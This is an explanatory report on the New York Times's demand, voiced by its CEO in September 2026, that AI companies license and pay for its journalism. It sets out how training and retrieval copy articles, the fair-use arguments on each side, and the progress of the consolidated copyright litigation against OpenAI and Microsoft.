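# The New York Times's demand that AI companies pay for its journalism

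## What Kopit Levien said and what the dispute is about

The New York Times Company says that any company that uses its journalism to build artificial intelligence needs its permission and has to pay. The claim concerns generative AI programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which write text when a user asks. Their makers developed them with enormous collections of text from the internet, including news articles. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over this in December 2023. The two companies reply that US copyright law allows them to use published articles this way without asking.

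Meredith Kopit Levien, the Times Company's president and chief executive, put the demand bluntly on September 9, 2026, when she said of AI companies that use the paper's work, "They have to pay us." Whether they do depends on questions of law and fact that the two sides dispute: whether training a model on news counts as fair use, how the companies collected the articles, and whether people read AI answers instead of the articles behind them. The two sides also disagree about what payment would cost and who would gain from it, and they would still disagree about that even if a court settled the other questions.

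### The statement of September 9

Kopit Levien was speaking at the Status Summit, a one-day conference that the media newsletter Status held at The Times Center, a hall in the Times's New York headquarters. LoGiurato (2026) reported from the event for Status in *The Status Summit’s Biggest Moments*. The programme (Status, 2026) listed her for a 10 a.m. conversation with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, about subscriptions, live events, video and business strategy. The session description did not mention AI.

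Katz (2026) gives the fullest account in *New York Times CEO Warns AI Companies*, a report for the entertainment news site TheWrap. Oliver Darcy, the founder of Status, pressed Kopit Levien about Google's AI search. She declined to discuss Google but said more generally that model makers that use Times work to develop generative AI tools "need a commercial agreement with us." She added, "We're not letting anybody off," and said the company was "prepared to enforce our rights where necessary." Any agreement would need the Times's permission, leave the Times in control of how a company uses its journalism, and provide compensation that the Times considers fair and sustainable.

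Kopit Levien's statement is both a bargaining position, consistent with the Times's licensing of its work to Amazon, and a legal claim. The claim holds only if the copying involved requires a license, which the court has yet to decide. Her reference to "developing" tools also fits building a model better than it fits a search feature that looks up articles on request, although the Times is suing over both.

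She had made a similar complaint on June 22, when she told an audience that the companies behind large language models, the kind of AI that powers ChatGPT, had taken the Times's work and used it "without our permission," according to Axios' *The one thing AI can't make* (2026). Axios put the Times's AI-related legal fees at roughly $20 million over two and a half years, and listed active suits against OpenAI and Microsoft and against Perplexity, an AI search company. Google, the company Darcy had asked about, was not on the list.

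Thompson's magazine, The Atlantic, had chosen to make a deal with OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI is disrupting the journalism industry* (2024) listed it alongside the Associated Press, the Financial Times, News Corp and Vox Media, which also had deals. Katz reports no reply from Thompson, but his earlier remarks suggest that the two executives disagree less than their choices imply. Willison's *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* (2024) quotes at length a 2024 interview in which Thompson said that deals like his help the industry by "setting a market," and that The Atlantic's deal made the Times more likely to win its lawsuit.

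### How an AI system uses a news article

An AI company can use an article for training or for retrieval, and the two uses involve different copies. To see where those copies arise, suppose that in 2019 the Times published a long investigation revealing that inspectors in a river town, Marlow Falls, had certified a bridge they had never visited.

Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers on large amounts of text until it can predict and produce text. OpenAI (2026) described its method step by step in a brief for a parallel case that book authors brought. *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI's companion brief for the news cases, explains how news articles came to be in the training data. OpenAI drew on Common Crawl, a non-profit whose software visits and saves web pages, and which offers the public an index of billions of pages. If that software visited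 the Marlow Falls story, the saved page was the first copy. OpenAI used a filtered version of the index, which would put a second copy on its own computers. It also built new datasets from a wide variety of other websites. OpenAI acknowledges that both the filtered index and the new datasets contained news articles.

A saved web page consists of thousands of lines of code with the article somewhere inside. OpenAI runs scripts that extract the article's text, which produces a third copy of the bridge story. This step may also have removed the reporter's byline, and the publishers have a separate legal claim about that loss. Other software then removes duplicates, turns the words into numbers called tokens (one for each word or piece of a word) and cuts the sequence into excerpts, which produces a fourth copy.

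Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. The model is essentially a very large formula with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. At each step, the software draws an excerpt, such as one that breaks off at "certified a bridge they had never." The model computes a probability for each word that might come next, perhaps 30 percent for "seen" and 5 percent for "visited." The software then compares those probabilities with the word the reporter wrote, "visited," and calculates the training loss, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true word. At 5 percent, the loss is about 3.0. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. If later adjustments raise the probability of "visited" to 50 percent, the loss on that word falls to about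 0.7.

OpenAI says this cycle repeats millions of times, and that a useful model needs hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words. One story among so many changes the parameters very little. The company also tests the model on text it held back from training, because good predictions there show that the model has learned general patterns of language. Later, in post-training, engineers adjust the model to answer questions and avoid harmful topics.

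It is harder to say whether the finished model contains another copy of the story. OpenAI says the model does not store any particular excerpt, but experts for both sides have got OpenAI's models to reproduce parts of some articles word for word. The company describes this as rare, and its safeguards aim to prevent it.

Retrieval means fetching articles when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to use in writing its answer. OpenAI added it in early 2023 because a trained model has no information about events after its training text ends. OpenAI calls the feature Browse, while the publishers call it retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

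Suppose someone asks ChatGPT in 2024 what became of the Marlow Falls inspectors. ChatGPT turns the question into a search query, adding context such as the date. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, returns links with a short snippet of each page, which gives OpenAI a copy of a sentence or two of the Times story. If the result looks relevant, OpenAI's software requests the page, and the Times's server sends a much fuller copy unless the Times has blocked such requests. Browse selects a limited, relevant excerpt, and the model uses it and excerpts from other sites to write an answer with links to the sources. The user does not see the excerpts. OpenAI says the model limits how many words from a single source can appear in the answer. An answer that still followed the reporter's sentences closely could itself be a copy.

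By OpenAI's count, in over 96 percent of the instances in which the publishers say that Browse copied their work during retrieval, the company received only search-result snippets from Bing and never requested the page from the publisher's site.

When OpenAI copies an article matters for the legal argument. For training, it copies articles in bulk before anyone has asked a question, and the model later answers from its parameters. For retrieval, it copies a particular article after a user asks a question the article may answer, often about the day's news. A judge could find one practice lawful and the other unlawful, and OpenAI defends them separately.

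### Copyright, licenses and fair use

Copyright gives the owner of a written work the exclusive right to copy it, with some exceptions. It covers the author's wording and arrangement but not facts. If the Times reports that nobody inspected the bridge at Marlow Falls, a rival newspaper may report the same fact that morning, but it may not reprint the Times's paragraphs. OpenAI bases much of its defense on this rule, quoting the Supreme Court's statement that the facts in a work become available to everyone "at the moment of publication." But software has to copy an article before it can extract facts or patterns from it. A large part of the lawsuit concerns whether that copying needs permission when most users never see the copy.

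A license is permission to use a copyrighted work, on agreed terms and usually for payment. The agreements Kopit Levien demands would be express licenses, set out in written contracts. Courts also recognize implied licenses, which they infer from an owner's conduct. OpenAI's fallback argument, which applies only to retrieval, is that publishers consented if they knew how to block its software but did not. The publishers reject this argument.

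Fair use is the rule that some copying needs no license. A party that has copied a work raises it as a defense, to show that the copying was lawful. Section 107 of the US Copyright Act lists four factors for judges to consider.

- The purpose and character of the use. Copying for a new purpose, or in a way that gives the material a new character, is transformative and weighs toward fair use. Commercial copying for the same purpose as the original weighs against it.
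- The nature of the copied work. Judges tolerate more copying from published, factual works than from unpublished or imaginative ones.
- The amount taken, both in length and in importance to the whole. Taking all of a work usually counts against the copier, but judges also consider how much the purpose required.
- The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value. Here a judge looks beyond the one defendant and considers what would happen if the same conduct became widespread.

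Judges weigh the factors together, case by case, rather than adding them up as a score, so lawyers who agree about every fact can still disagree about the result. Lawyers usually argue most about the first and fourth factors. The difference between training and retrieval also matters most for these two, because a copy made for training can differ from one made for retrieval in its purpose and in whether it competes with the original.

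### The lawsuit so far

The Times's case is one of a group that *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) traces to two complaints from late 2023. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September over the use of books, and the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December. Other publishers followed. In April 2025 the federal panel that groups related lawsuits sent a dozen similar cases to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Times, the Daily News group, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis now argue together there as the News plaintiffs.

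Stein's court has since narrowed the dispute. In a 2025 opinion, he wrote that two works are not substantially similar in law if they share only facts and ideas. OpenAI reads this as rejecting the publishers' claim that a model infringes when it summarizes the facts in their articles. In its latest complaint, the Times still objects to answers that closely summarize its articles, so the two sides disagree about how much the opinion settled. Citing another order, OpenAI says the case covers only seven models, from GPT-3, trained in 2020, to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Its newer models are outside the case, although a ruling would plainly matter for them.

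On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the News plaintiffs all asked Stein to decide the central questions by summary judgment, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The figure in that headline is the publishers' count of the articles taken. Summary judgment is a ruling without trial, which a judge may give when the facts that matter are not in real dispute. Each side argues that the undisputed facts entitle it to win. Stein can refuse both sides' motions, or rule on some questions and leave others for a jury. Traffic figures, revenue comparisons and executives' internal comments are redacted in the public versions of the filings, so outsiders cannot check some of the strongest evidence on either side.

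Microsoft argues that fair use covers the use of books and news articles to train the model behind Copilot, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. The Authors Guild and its co-plaintiffs filed their own motion, asking the court to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed by pirating books, copying them for training and trading them with each other. The US Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI the same week, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). Kopit Levien appeared at the Status Summit five days after the motions, when the Times had just told the court in detail why it thought the companies owed it money.

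The News plaintiffs replied to the defendants' motions on October 23 with a 76-page brief, which PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases, summarizes in *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The publishers argue that neither training nor retrieval is fair use and that the defendants must address market harm. They also deny granting any implied license. OpenAI filed its opposition to the authors' motion the same day, largely under seal.

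In October Stein also removed from the record a study which suggested that AI-written books were displacing books by people. Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI had accused the study's author of failing to disclose a conflict of interest over funding. The author denies any conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose removing the study. Because the study concerned books, its removal affects the authors' case more directly than the Times's.

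The motions drew unusually many amicus briefs, which are filings by people and organizations outside a case who want to inform the court. Albanese counted 52 by the October 30 deadline: 26 for the plaintiffs, 18 for the defendants and eight neutral. The final number is higher, since Stein approved 56 on November 6, according to Hendrix. The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, and the investigative newsroom ProPublica backed the plaintiffs. The American Library Association and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, backed OpenAI and Microsoft. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, supported neither side.

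The last round of the parties' own briefs was also due on November 6. The Authors Guild said in a November 24 notice, *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), that briefing in its case was complete and that the court would schedule a hearing before deciding. In September, Axios expected Stein to rule within months on whether the case, or key parts of it, should go to trial in 2027. As of early December 2026, he appears not to have announced a hearing date or ruled.

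## The Times's case for permission, control and payment

Kopit Levien's three conditions for any agreement with an AI company were permission, control, and fair and sustainable compensation. A. G. Sulzberger, the paper's publisher and the company's chairman, had explained the reasoning behind such terms in a June 2026 speech to the World News Media Congress, an international meeting of news publishers. The text is in the Reuters Institute's *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how)* (2026). Lawyers for the News plaintiffs used some of this reasoning as legal argument in their brief of October 23.

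### Why control is a separate demand from money

Suppose Congress let any AI company copy any news article for a fixed fee. The Times would receive money, but it could not decide whether a company may use its articles at all (permission) or what the company may do with them afterwards (control).

If the Times licensed its Marlow Falls investigation on its own terms, it could let a company retrieve the story to answer questions but not train on it. It could also limit the length of excerpts, require a link, or end the arrangement after a year. For training, the Times needs to set its terms before the copying starts. Once the story has changed a model's parameters, engineers have no simple way to remove its influence, so a later objection can lead to compensation but would do little to undo the use.

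The Times also has a commercial reason to care how AI products use its journalism, because most of its revenue comes from subscriptions. Digital-only subscriptions brought in $421.3 million of its $768.5 million total revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* (Katz, 2026). An AI product that gave people so much Times reporting that they canceled their subscriptions could cost the company more than a license fee brought in. A fee agreed in advance would not rise to cover that loss, but a contract limiting what the product could show might prevent it.

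Sulzberger also raised accuracy, citing research by the European Broadcasting Union which found that leading AI assistants significantly misrepresented the news in nearly half of their answers. Newer models may well do better. But if a chatbot tells users the Times reported that inspectors were convicted, when prosecutors had only charged them, the paper's reputation suffers whether or not the chatbot's maker has paid the Times.

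Control also affects the price, since a seller who cannot refuse has little to bargain with. Sulzberger told publishers that the technology companies "have already taken your content and intend to use it regardless." He advised them to judge any offer by whether the payment comes close to fair value and whether they would keep a meaningful say over the use of their work.

Outsiders have more reason to resist the Times's demand for control than its demand for money. A publisher that could veto uses might refuse a license to a tool that checks its articles for errors or compares its coverage with a rival's. Fair use exists partly to keep copyright owners from vetoing criticism and research. The Times's case for control is therefore stronger for products that deliver its reporting to readers than for tools that analyze it.

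### Three meanings of "have to pay"

"They have to pay us" can be a claim about law, morals, or what companies will find sensible. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

As a claim about law, Kopit Levien's statement is true only if at least some of the copying falls within the Times's copyright and fair use does not excuse it. The Times has to win that argument separately for training and for retrieval. Even a complete victory would secure less than her words suggest. A court could award damages for past copying and might order the companies to stop, but their legal duty would be to get permission or leave the articles out, so a company that disliked the Times's price could do without them.

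Even if the Times lost in court, AI companies could still have a moral duty to it. Sulzberger appealed to such a duty when he said that intellectual property rights fit a basic understanding that "stealing is wrong." That wording assumes that the Times was entitled to withhold its articles from this use, which is the point in dispute. A better argument would be that a company owes something to the people whose costly work it profits from if its use makes that work harder to fund.

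That principle needs a limit. A lawyer may win clients after reading about the Marlow Falls inspectors, and a rival paper may sell copies by following up the story, yet few people would say that either owes the Times a fee. The Times has to show that AI companies are different. Sulzberger argues that they take the reporting, offer it to the same audience and do no reporting of their own. He said he would welcome the competition if they put their own reporters on the ground. His argument depends heavily on AI products drawing readers away, because an AI company that doesn't do so looks much more like the lawyer.

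The claim may also be a forecast that prudent companies will pay, which could come true even if they owe nothing. A company gains from a license whenever the fee is lower than the sum of its expected loss in court, the legal bills it avoids, and the value to it of reliable access to the articles. For example, a hypothetical company might see a 90 percent chance of winning in court and a 10 percent chance of losing $1 billion, and expect $30 million in legal costs. It would gain by paying any fee below $130 million (10 percent of $1 billion, plus $30 million), even if it put no value on access.

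Sulzberger finds it troubling that OpenAI has signed deals with several publishers while arguing in court that it needs no license. He also said that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been unwilling to pay for the journalism it uses.

Sulzberger also argued that paying is in the companies' own interest, because AI products will have less new information to draw on if newsrooms shrink. This is probably true for the industry as a whole, but it gives a single company little reason to pay, since that company benefits just as much when its competitors pay for the reporting. Whether the forecast comes true therefore depends mostly on whether publishers can sue effectively or keep the companies' software off their sites.

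Kopit Levien's phrases, "need a commercial agreement" and "enforce our rights," fit the legal meaning best. Sulzberger switches between all three meanings in his speech, which makes the speech persuasive to publishers but harder to test.

### The argument from the cost of reporting

The Times argues that reporting is expensive, that AI companies build their products from it and use it in their answers, that those products compete with it for readers, and that the companies could buy licenses instead of copying without permission. If all four claims are true, free copying lets AI companies benefit from reporting without paying for it, and publishers will eventually produce less of it.

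Sulzberger supported the premise about cost with figures for 2025. The Times spent over $2 billion that year to publish nearly half a million works, including photos, videos and podcasts. It sent journalists to 155 countries and had more than 70 journalists and support staff in Ukraine.

The $2 billion must cover much more than reporting. Quarterly figures from The New York Times Company (2026) add up to operating costs of about $2.4 billion for 2025, including marketing, software development and administration. "Cost of revenue," the line that includes journalists' pay, made up 58 percent of operating costs in the first quarter of 2025. But the argument holds even if reporting costs much less than $2 billion. Whoever reports a story first bears most of its cost, and repeating it costs almost nothing. A reporter may spend months on the Marlow Falls inspection records, while a chatbot can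 restate the finding in seconds.

To show that AI companies rely on journalism, Sulzberger said that the Times was the largest source of proprietary data in a major dataset used to train many models. He also quoted a Microsoft vice president as saying that "premium content meaningfully improves response quality." The Times alleges in its *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) that OpenAI and Microsoft particularly emphasized its articles when they built their models, which would suggest that the companies considered the articles more valuable than ordinary web pages.

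The largest source can still supply only a small share of the training text. If the 10.8 million articles that the News plaintiffs say the companies took averaged 1,000 words, they would make up about 4 percent of a training set of 300 billion words, and only about a tenth of 1 percent of a set of 10 trillion. Giving the articles extra weight in training would raise those shares, and good writing may contribute more to a model than its share of the words. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that most of a large modern model's general ability comes from these publishers' work.

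According to PayAuthors, the publishers' lawyers also argue that OpenAI and Microsoft had no sufficient justification for copying news, because the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need it to generalize. The lawyers rely on the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision, under which a copier whose purpose is close to the original's needs a good reason for the copying. They say the purpose is the same because both the articles and the chatbots deliver news to readers.

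That argument may help in court, but it seems to conflict with Sulzberger's claim that AI models depend on journalism. Both can be right if news adds little to a model's ability to use language but greatly improves its answers about recent events. In that case, the Times's articles are worth more for retrieval than for training, and a company that disliked the price for training could train its models without them.

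The Times told the court that OpenAI and Microsoft copied its work at scale to build commercial substitutes, Axios reports. Sulzberger pointed to a launch page for Microsoft's AI search engine that invited people to chat "instead of clicking through links." He cited a study that found AI models send readers to publishers at a rate 96 percent lower than Google search does. He also said that traffic to the largest newspapers had fallen by more than 45 percent on average over four years, as the AI race intensified.

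The fall in traffic is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many things changed in those four years and the figure does not separate AI's effect from the others. The Times's accounts show no obvious damage either. It added about 420,000 digital-only subscribers in the third quarter of 2026, and Katz reports that net income rose 19.2 percent. The Times could reply that it would have grown faster without AI answers, and that its games and recipes help hide losses in news. Both are possible, but company totals do not show whether either is true.

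The last premise is that licensing is practical. If companies had no realistic way to get permission, requiring it would amount to a ban. Amazon's deal with the Times and OpenAI's deals with other publishers show that large companies can agree on terms. Some publishers also accept micropayments, small sums paid each time an AI company collects and uses an article. The Times says in its complaint that it spent months negotiating for fair value before it sued.

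Sulzberger himself doubts that licensing deals or micropayments can make up for the readers and revenue that publishers lose to AI products. He said that many smaller news organizations had received no offer, and that the vast majority of publishers expected no significant income from AI platforms. So the evidence for this premise is good for large publishers but thin for the rest. The Times would explain that AI companies offer little because they can copy for free, and that offers would improve if courts or legislatures stopped the copying. That is plausible, but a company that had to pay might equally well sign a few large publishers and ignore the small ones.

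### Nobody owns the facts

OpenAI objects that copyright does not cover the facts in a news story. That is correct, but the publishers reply that they are claiming the wording, not the facts. In October they told the judge that the technology companies imagine a world where they can freely copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

The reply is right about the copies a company makes before anyone asks a question. The saved web page and the text a script extracts from it both contain the reporter's full wording, so copyright covers them whatever the company wanted them for. OpenAI needs fair use or another defense to excuse those copies. The freedom to repeat facts is not enough by itself, although it may help show that OpenAI had a legitimate purpose.

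The reply also works against an answer that repeats the reporter's paragraphs, but such answers appear to be rare. OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, according to PPC Land, or about one in every 830,000. OpenAI is a defendant, however, and its count of verbatim passages would miss answers that closely follow an article but change a few words.

The publishers have a much weaker case against an answer that gives the facts in new words. The Times has no better claim to such an answer than to a rival newspaper's report of the same facts. Judge Stein's 2025 opinion on news summaries supports the same conclusion. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) notes that OpenAI later relied on that decision against book authors, arguing that ChatGPT's disputed answers about their books were comparable to the news summaries.

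The right that the Times can enforce does not fully cover the harm it complains of. When Sulzberger described what reporters add to the public record, he listed mostly information: a surprising fact, a telling detail, a secret document. He fears that people will get that information from a chatbot and never open the article, but the chatbot's answer may contain none of the article's protected wording.

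The publishers try to address the gap by pointing to the earlier copying, which they can say needed permission however the company later phrased the answer. This argument is reasonable, but if a reader would have been just as satisfied by facts that anyone was free to publish, it is not clear that the copying caused the loss.

The best practical reason for the Times to insist on control may be that it could negotiate a license with protections it would not get from winning the lawsuit. Sulzberger cited a study in which OpenAI credited the news organizations that had uncovered the information in just 1 percent of responses. Copyright generally does not require anyone to credit the source of a fact, but a license can. It can also limit how soon a chatbot may summarize a new investigation, or how much of it a summary may reveal.

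### What enforcement has meant so far

The Times had been suing OpenAI and Microsoft for more than two and a half years when Kopit Levien said that it was "prepared to enforce our rights." OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* lists an order of August 6, 2026, in which the court dismissed some of the Times's claims in that case.

The Times sued Perplexity in December 2025. Perplexity sells an "answer engine," which searches the web and writes a reply from what it finds, so the case concerns retrieval more directly than pretraining. Sulzberger accused the company of openly defying the norm against secretly collecting pages from websites that have refused permission. The suit was still active in June 2026, and no court appears to have ruled by early December 2026 on whether Perplexity's copying was lawful.

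The Times may face a defense that Perplexity has raised in a similar suit by CNN. Perplexity has asked a New York federal judge to narrow that case, arguing that it is not liable for automated responses to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. If judges accept this argument, publishers will have to base their claims more on the copies Perplexity makes when it collects and stores their articles than on the answers users see.

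In early November 2026, the Times also joined regional newspapers in accusing Brave Software, which makes a web browser and search engine, of being a "dealer" in news articles. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports their allegation that Brave collected the articles from the internet and sold them to leading AI companies as training data. Targeting a supplier makes sense if AI companies can get articles from intermediaries, since suing one developer at a time would leave the supply in place.

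Still, "We're not letting anybody off" goes further than the Times's record in court, because several large AI companies so far face only the threat of a suit. Sulzberger criticized Meta and Anthropic by name in June, but neither was a defendant in the active suits that Axios listed that month. A publisher may have good reasons to choose its cases, including cost, and a win against OpenAI would put pressure on the other companies.

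The Times has listed its generative AI litigation costs separately in its financial reports since the first quarter of 2024, saying that they arise from unusual proceedings and do not reflect its ordinary business. The 2026 figures come from The New York Times Company for the first quarter, PPC Land's *New York Times digital ad revenue gains 20.7% to $114 million* (2026) for the second, and 久遠's *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増* (2026), a report for the Japanese trade site Media Innovation, for the third. The figure for the third quarter of 2025 comes from TheWrap's *The New York Times Tops 12 Million Subscribers for First Time*.

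| Quarter | AI litigation costs, 2025 | AI litigation costs, 2026 | Share of revenue, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.4 million | $4.2 million | 0.6% |
| Second | $3.5 million | $4.6 million | 0.6% |
| Third | $2.4 million | $3.8 million | 0.5% |

The New York Times Company spent $12.6 million on the litigation in the first nine months of 2026, up from $10.3 million in the same months of 2025. Those two periods alone total $22.9 million, so spending since the litigation began is well above the $20 million that Sulzberger said it had passed in June.

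The Times can afford to litigate for years, which makes the threat behind Kopit Levien's demand credible. It held $1.22 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June 2026 and had no outstanding debt, according to PPC Land. The publishers' position on damages adds to the threat. They argue that statutory damages apply to each article separately, so a defendant's potential bill would grow with every article it had copied.

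Sulzberger acknowledged that most news organizations lack the money to enforce their rights in court, and he urged them to work through trade associations, join amicus briefs and lobby legislators together. One of the laws he proposed would require AI companies to disclose when and how they use news articles. Without that information, a small newsroom may not know that it has a claim.

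## The case that training on news needs no license

OpenAI and Microsoft argue that copyright stops others from republishing a reporter's wording but gives a newspaper no claim over what a person or a machine learns from the article. They could refuse to pay for training on these grounds even if they agreed with everything Sulzberger said about the cost of reporting.

### From the copied article to the finished product

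In its brief in the news cases, OpenAI says that it used text from the web to distill broad patterns of human language and facts about the world. From the Marlow Falls story and millions of other texts, a model might learn that officials "certify" things, that news reports usually name the source of a claim, and that bridges need inspecting. OpenAI argues that nobody owns "language, grammar, or style," just as nobody owns facts. It adds that some of the publishers' works contain very little wording to protect, such as a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of Colorado snow totals.

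OpenAI defends the copies it made during training by arguing that readers never see them. The copies stay on the company's computers, and in its brief against the book authors, OpenAI described how it tries to keep a finished model from repeating them. It deletes duplicate passages, because a model is more likely to memorize a passage that appears hundreds of times, and adjusts training to favor general patterns over the quirks of single texts. It also trains the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and uses a filter to check answers against passages the model tended to repeat in the company's tests.

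OpenAI compares its copying with that done by the makers of plagiarism checkers for student essays and search tools for scanned books. Both copied whole works without permission, and courts found the copying lawful. A plagiarism checker shows a teacher that two essays match, but nobody uses it to read essays.

The companies also argue that the copying has a new purpose. Reporters write articles for people to read, whereas OpenAI copied the articles to build a program that can draft an email, translate a letter or write computer code. Over a billion people now use that program. Microsoft made the same argument against the book authors, calling training an "exceedingly transformative way to use written works," according to MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026).

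OpenAI also argues that training does the publishers no harm that copyright recognizes, because output worded differently from an article does not replace the article's wording. Most of the Times works at issue are also old, with over 95 percent published before OpenAI existed and two-thirds before 1981. Learning from ChatGPT what happened in 1975 does not give someone less reason to buy a current paper.

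The Times can answer that it lost the license fees OpenAI should have paid. OpenAI objects that this reasoning is circular, because the Times had a fee to lose only if it was entitled to charge one, which is the question before the court. Sag (2026), a law professor who formally supports neither party, argues similarly in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses. The objection is good, but OpenAI cannot simply assume that the Times was not entitled to a fee. If the use is not transformative, a lost fee may be real harm, so a judge has to decide whether the use has a transformative purpose before deciding whether the lost fee counts as harm.

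That makes the claim about purpose the most important part of the case, and the claim depends on how one describes what OpenAI was doing. Calculating the probability of the next word is plainly unlike reading the news, but OpenAI did this to build a product that people use, among other things, to find out about the world. OpenAI's own statement that models learn facts as well as language brings its purpose closer to a newspaper's. The company can reply that anyone may use facts, and that most of what a general-purpose model does has nothing to do with news. This reply is more convincing for pretraining than for retrieval, which starts from a user's question.

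### Learning from other people's work

Supporters of OpenAI also compare training to how people learn. Lawyers for the Justice Department gave the court the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to see how the sentences worked. Didion went on to sell books in the same market as Hemingway's, and nobody thinks she owed him a fee for each one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation says lawsuits that target AI models by challenging their training threaten free expression. EFF writes that training and learning "by anyone" should be safe from restrictive rights holders.

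The Didion example is closer to AI training than most comparisons with human readers because she made a copy, but she made it by hand and for herself. An AI company makes millions of copies with software and sells what it builds from them. Scale alone doesn't determine whether the company needs a license, since a search engine copies just as much, but a practice that costs authors no money when one teenager does it could cost them a good deal when a large company does. The comparison shows that the Times should not be able to charge for its articles' influence on a model's prose, but not whether the company needed permission to copy them.

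A better independent argument is that requiring a license would also burden other people who copy works to analyze them. The American Library Association and the Association of Research Libraries filed a joint brief for OpenAI with the American Council of the Blind and two technology trade groups. Courts have relied on fair use to protect services for people who cannot read print and tools for searching scanned books. A historian tracing a century of newspaper coverage of bridge safety needs software that copies every article, even though nobody will read most of the copies. If copying for analysis required a license, historians and libraries would need one too, and they have far less money than OpenAI.

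Writers also disagree among themselves. Authors Alliance, a non-profit that promotes wide access to authors' work, backed OpenAI while the Authors Guild was suing it. Authors rely on fair use when they quote a letter in a biography or parody a famous novel, so narrowing it could make their own work harder. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed in a separate case that music publishers brought against Anthropic, likewise argues that training and using generative AI serve the purposes of copyright.

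A judge could try to protect libraries by ruling only against commercial AI products, since whether a use is commercial is part of the first fair use factor. The line would be hard to draw, because a company's copying can also serve non-commercial institutions. When Google scanned millions of books for its search tool, the libraries that lent the books could keep digital copies. A ruling based on evidence that chatbots take readers from publishers would threaten libraries less than a ruling that the copying itself infringes copyright.

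### The October 30 post and the missing briefs

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI published "Fair use benefits everyone," a post with excerpts from 20 court filings supporting its position. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) lists the filers, who include the library groups, computer scientists, the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, two former members of Congress and the US government. The Pulitzer Prize-winning journalist Ron Suskind filed with a law professor. OpenAI accused the Times of asking everyone to ignore half a century of legal history in pursuit of "an undeserved payday."

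The list shows that support for OpenAI extends well beyond the AI industry. But OpenAI mentioned no briefs for the publishers and did not say how many briefs outsiders had filed in total. It also left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which agreed that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but said that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. It did quote Sag, whom Hendrix lists as supporting neither party, although much of Sag's brief favors OpenAI.

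The publishers' allies have been inaccurate about the numbers too. Harfield (2026) says in the headline of *Majority of 'In Re*, an article for the Copyright Alliance, that most of the 52 briefs supported the copyright owners. Albanese counted exactly half. Neither error matters much, because the judge will not decide the case by counting briefs, but a reader of only one side's account would misjudge how divided outside opinion is.

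Whether a payday would be "undeserved" depends on whether training is fair use, and the phrase leaves out the Times's demand for control.

OpenAI also says on its page about the lawsuit that the Times used its technology for a Pulitzer-winning story. In court, it described ChatExplorer, a tool that Times staff use to access its models. These examples are good evidence that the models help journalists but little evidence that OpenAI was entitled to the articles it trained them on, because a newspaper can find a product useful and still object to how its maker got the materials.

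### The Justice Department takes OpenAI's side

The federal government told Judge Stein that training on copyrighted text is fair use. It did so in a statement of interest, a filing that lets it give its view in a lawsuit between other parties. The filing appears to be the government's first brief on AI training and is advisory rather than binding, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). Albanese dates it to September 4, 2026, but every page of the copy published as The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) has a court stamp of September 1. The government's lawyers therefore wrote it before the two sides filed their motions for summary judgment, with the evidence on market harm, on September 4.

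In much of the filing, the department repeats OpenAI's argument that training is transformative and shows nothing to the public. It adds three claims about the national interest.

Its lawyers argue that the public benefits of AI models "far outweigh any competitive harm" to publishers. They say the models help people write stories, compose songs and do research. They mention that Times writers themselves use such models, and that an independent writer who has taught physics used one while disputing the Times's reporting on how much water data centers use. Judges may consider public benefits under the fourth fair use factor. But the department counts all the benefits of AI models, when the relevant ones are those that would disappear if companies had to pay. If OpenAI would have built much the same model after buying licenses, or without the news articles, then most of the good it does would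 have happened anyway.

The department also claims that free training helps smaller companies. Its lawyers say that only the largest technology firms could afford to license everything, and that most of the money would go to older media companies because they have published so much. They say the likely result is "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies." Small publishers can also use AI models to illustrate or edit their work, and the models can direct readers to sources that challenge the mainstream.

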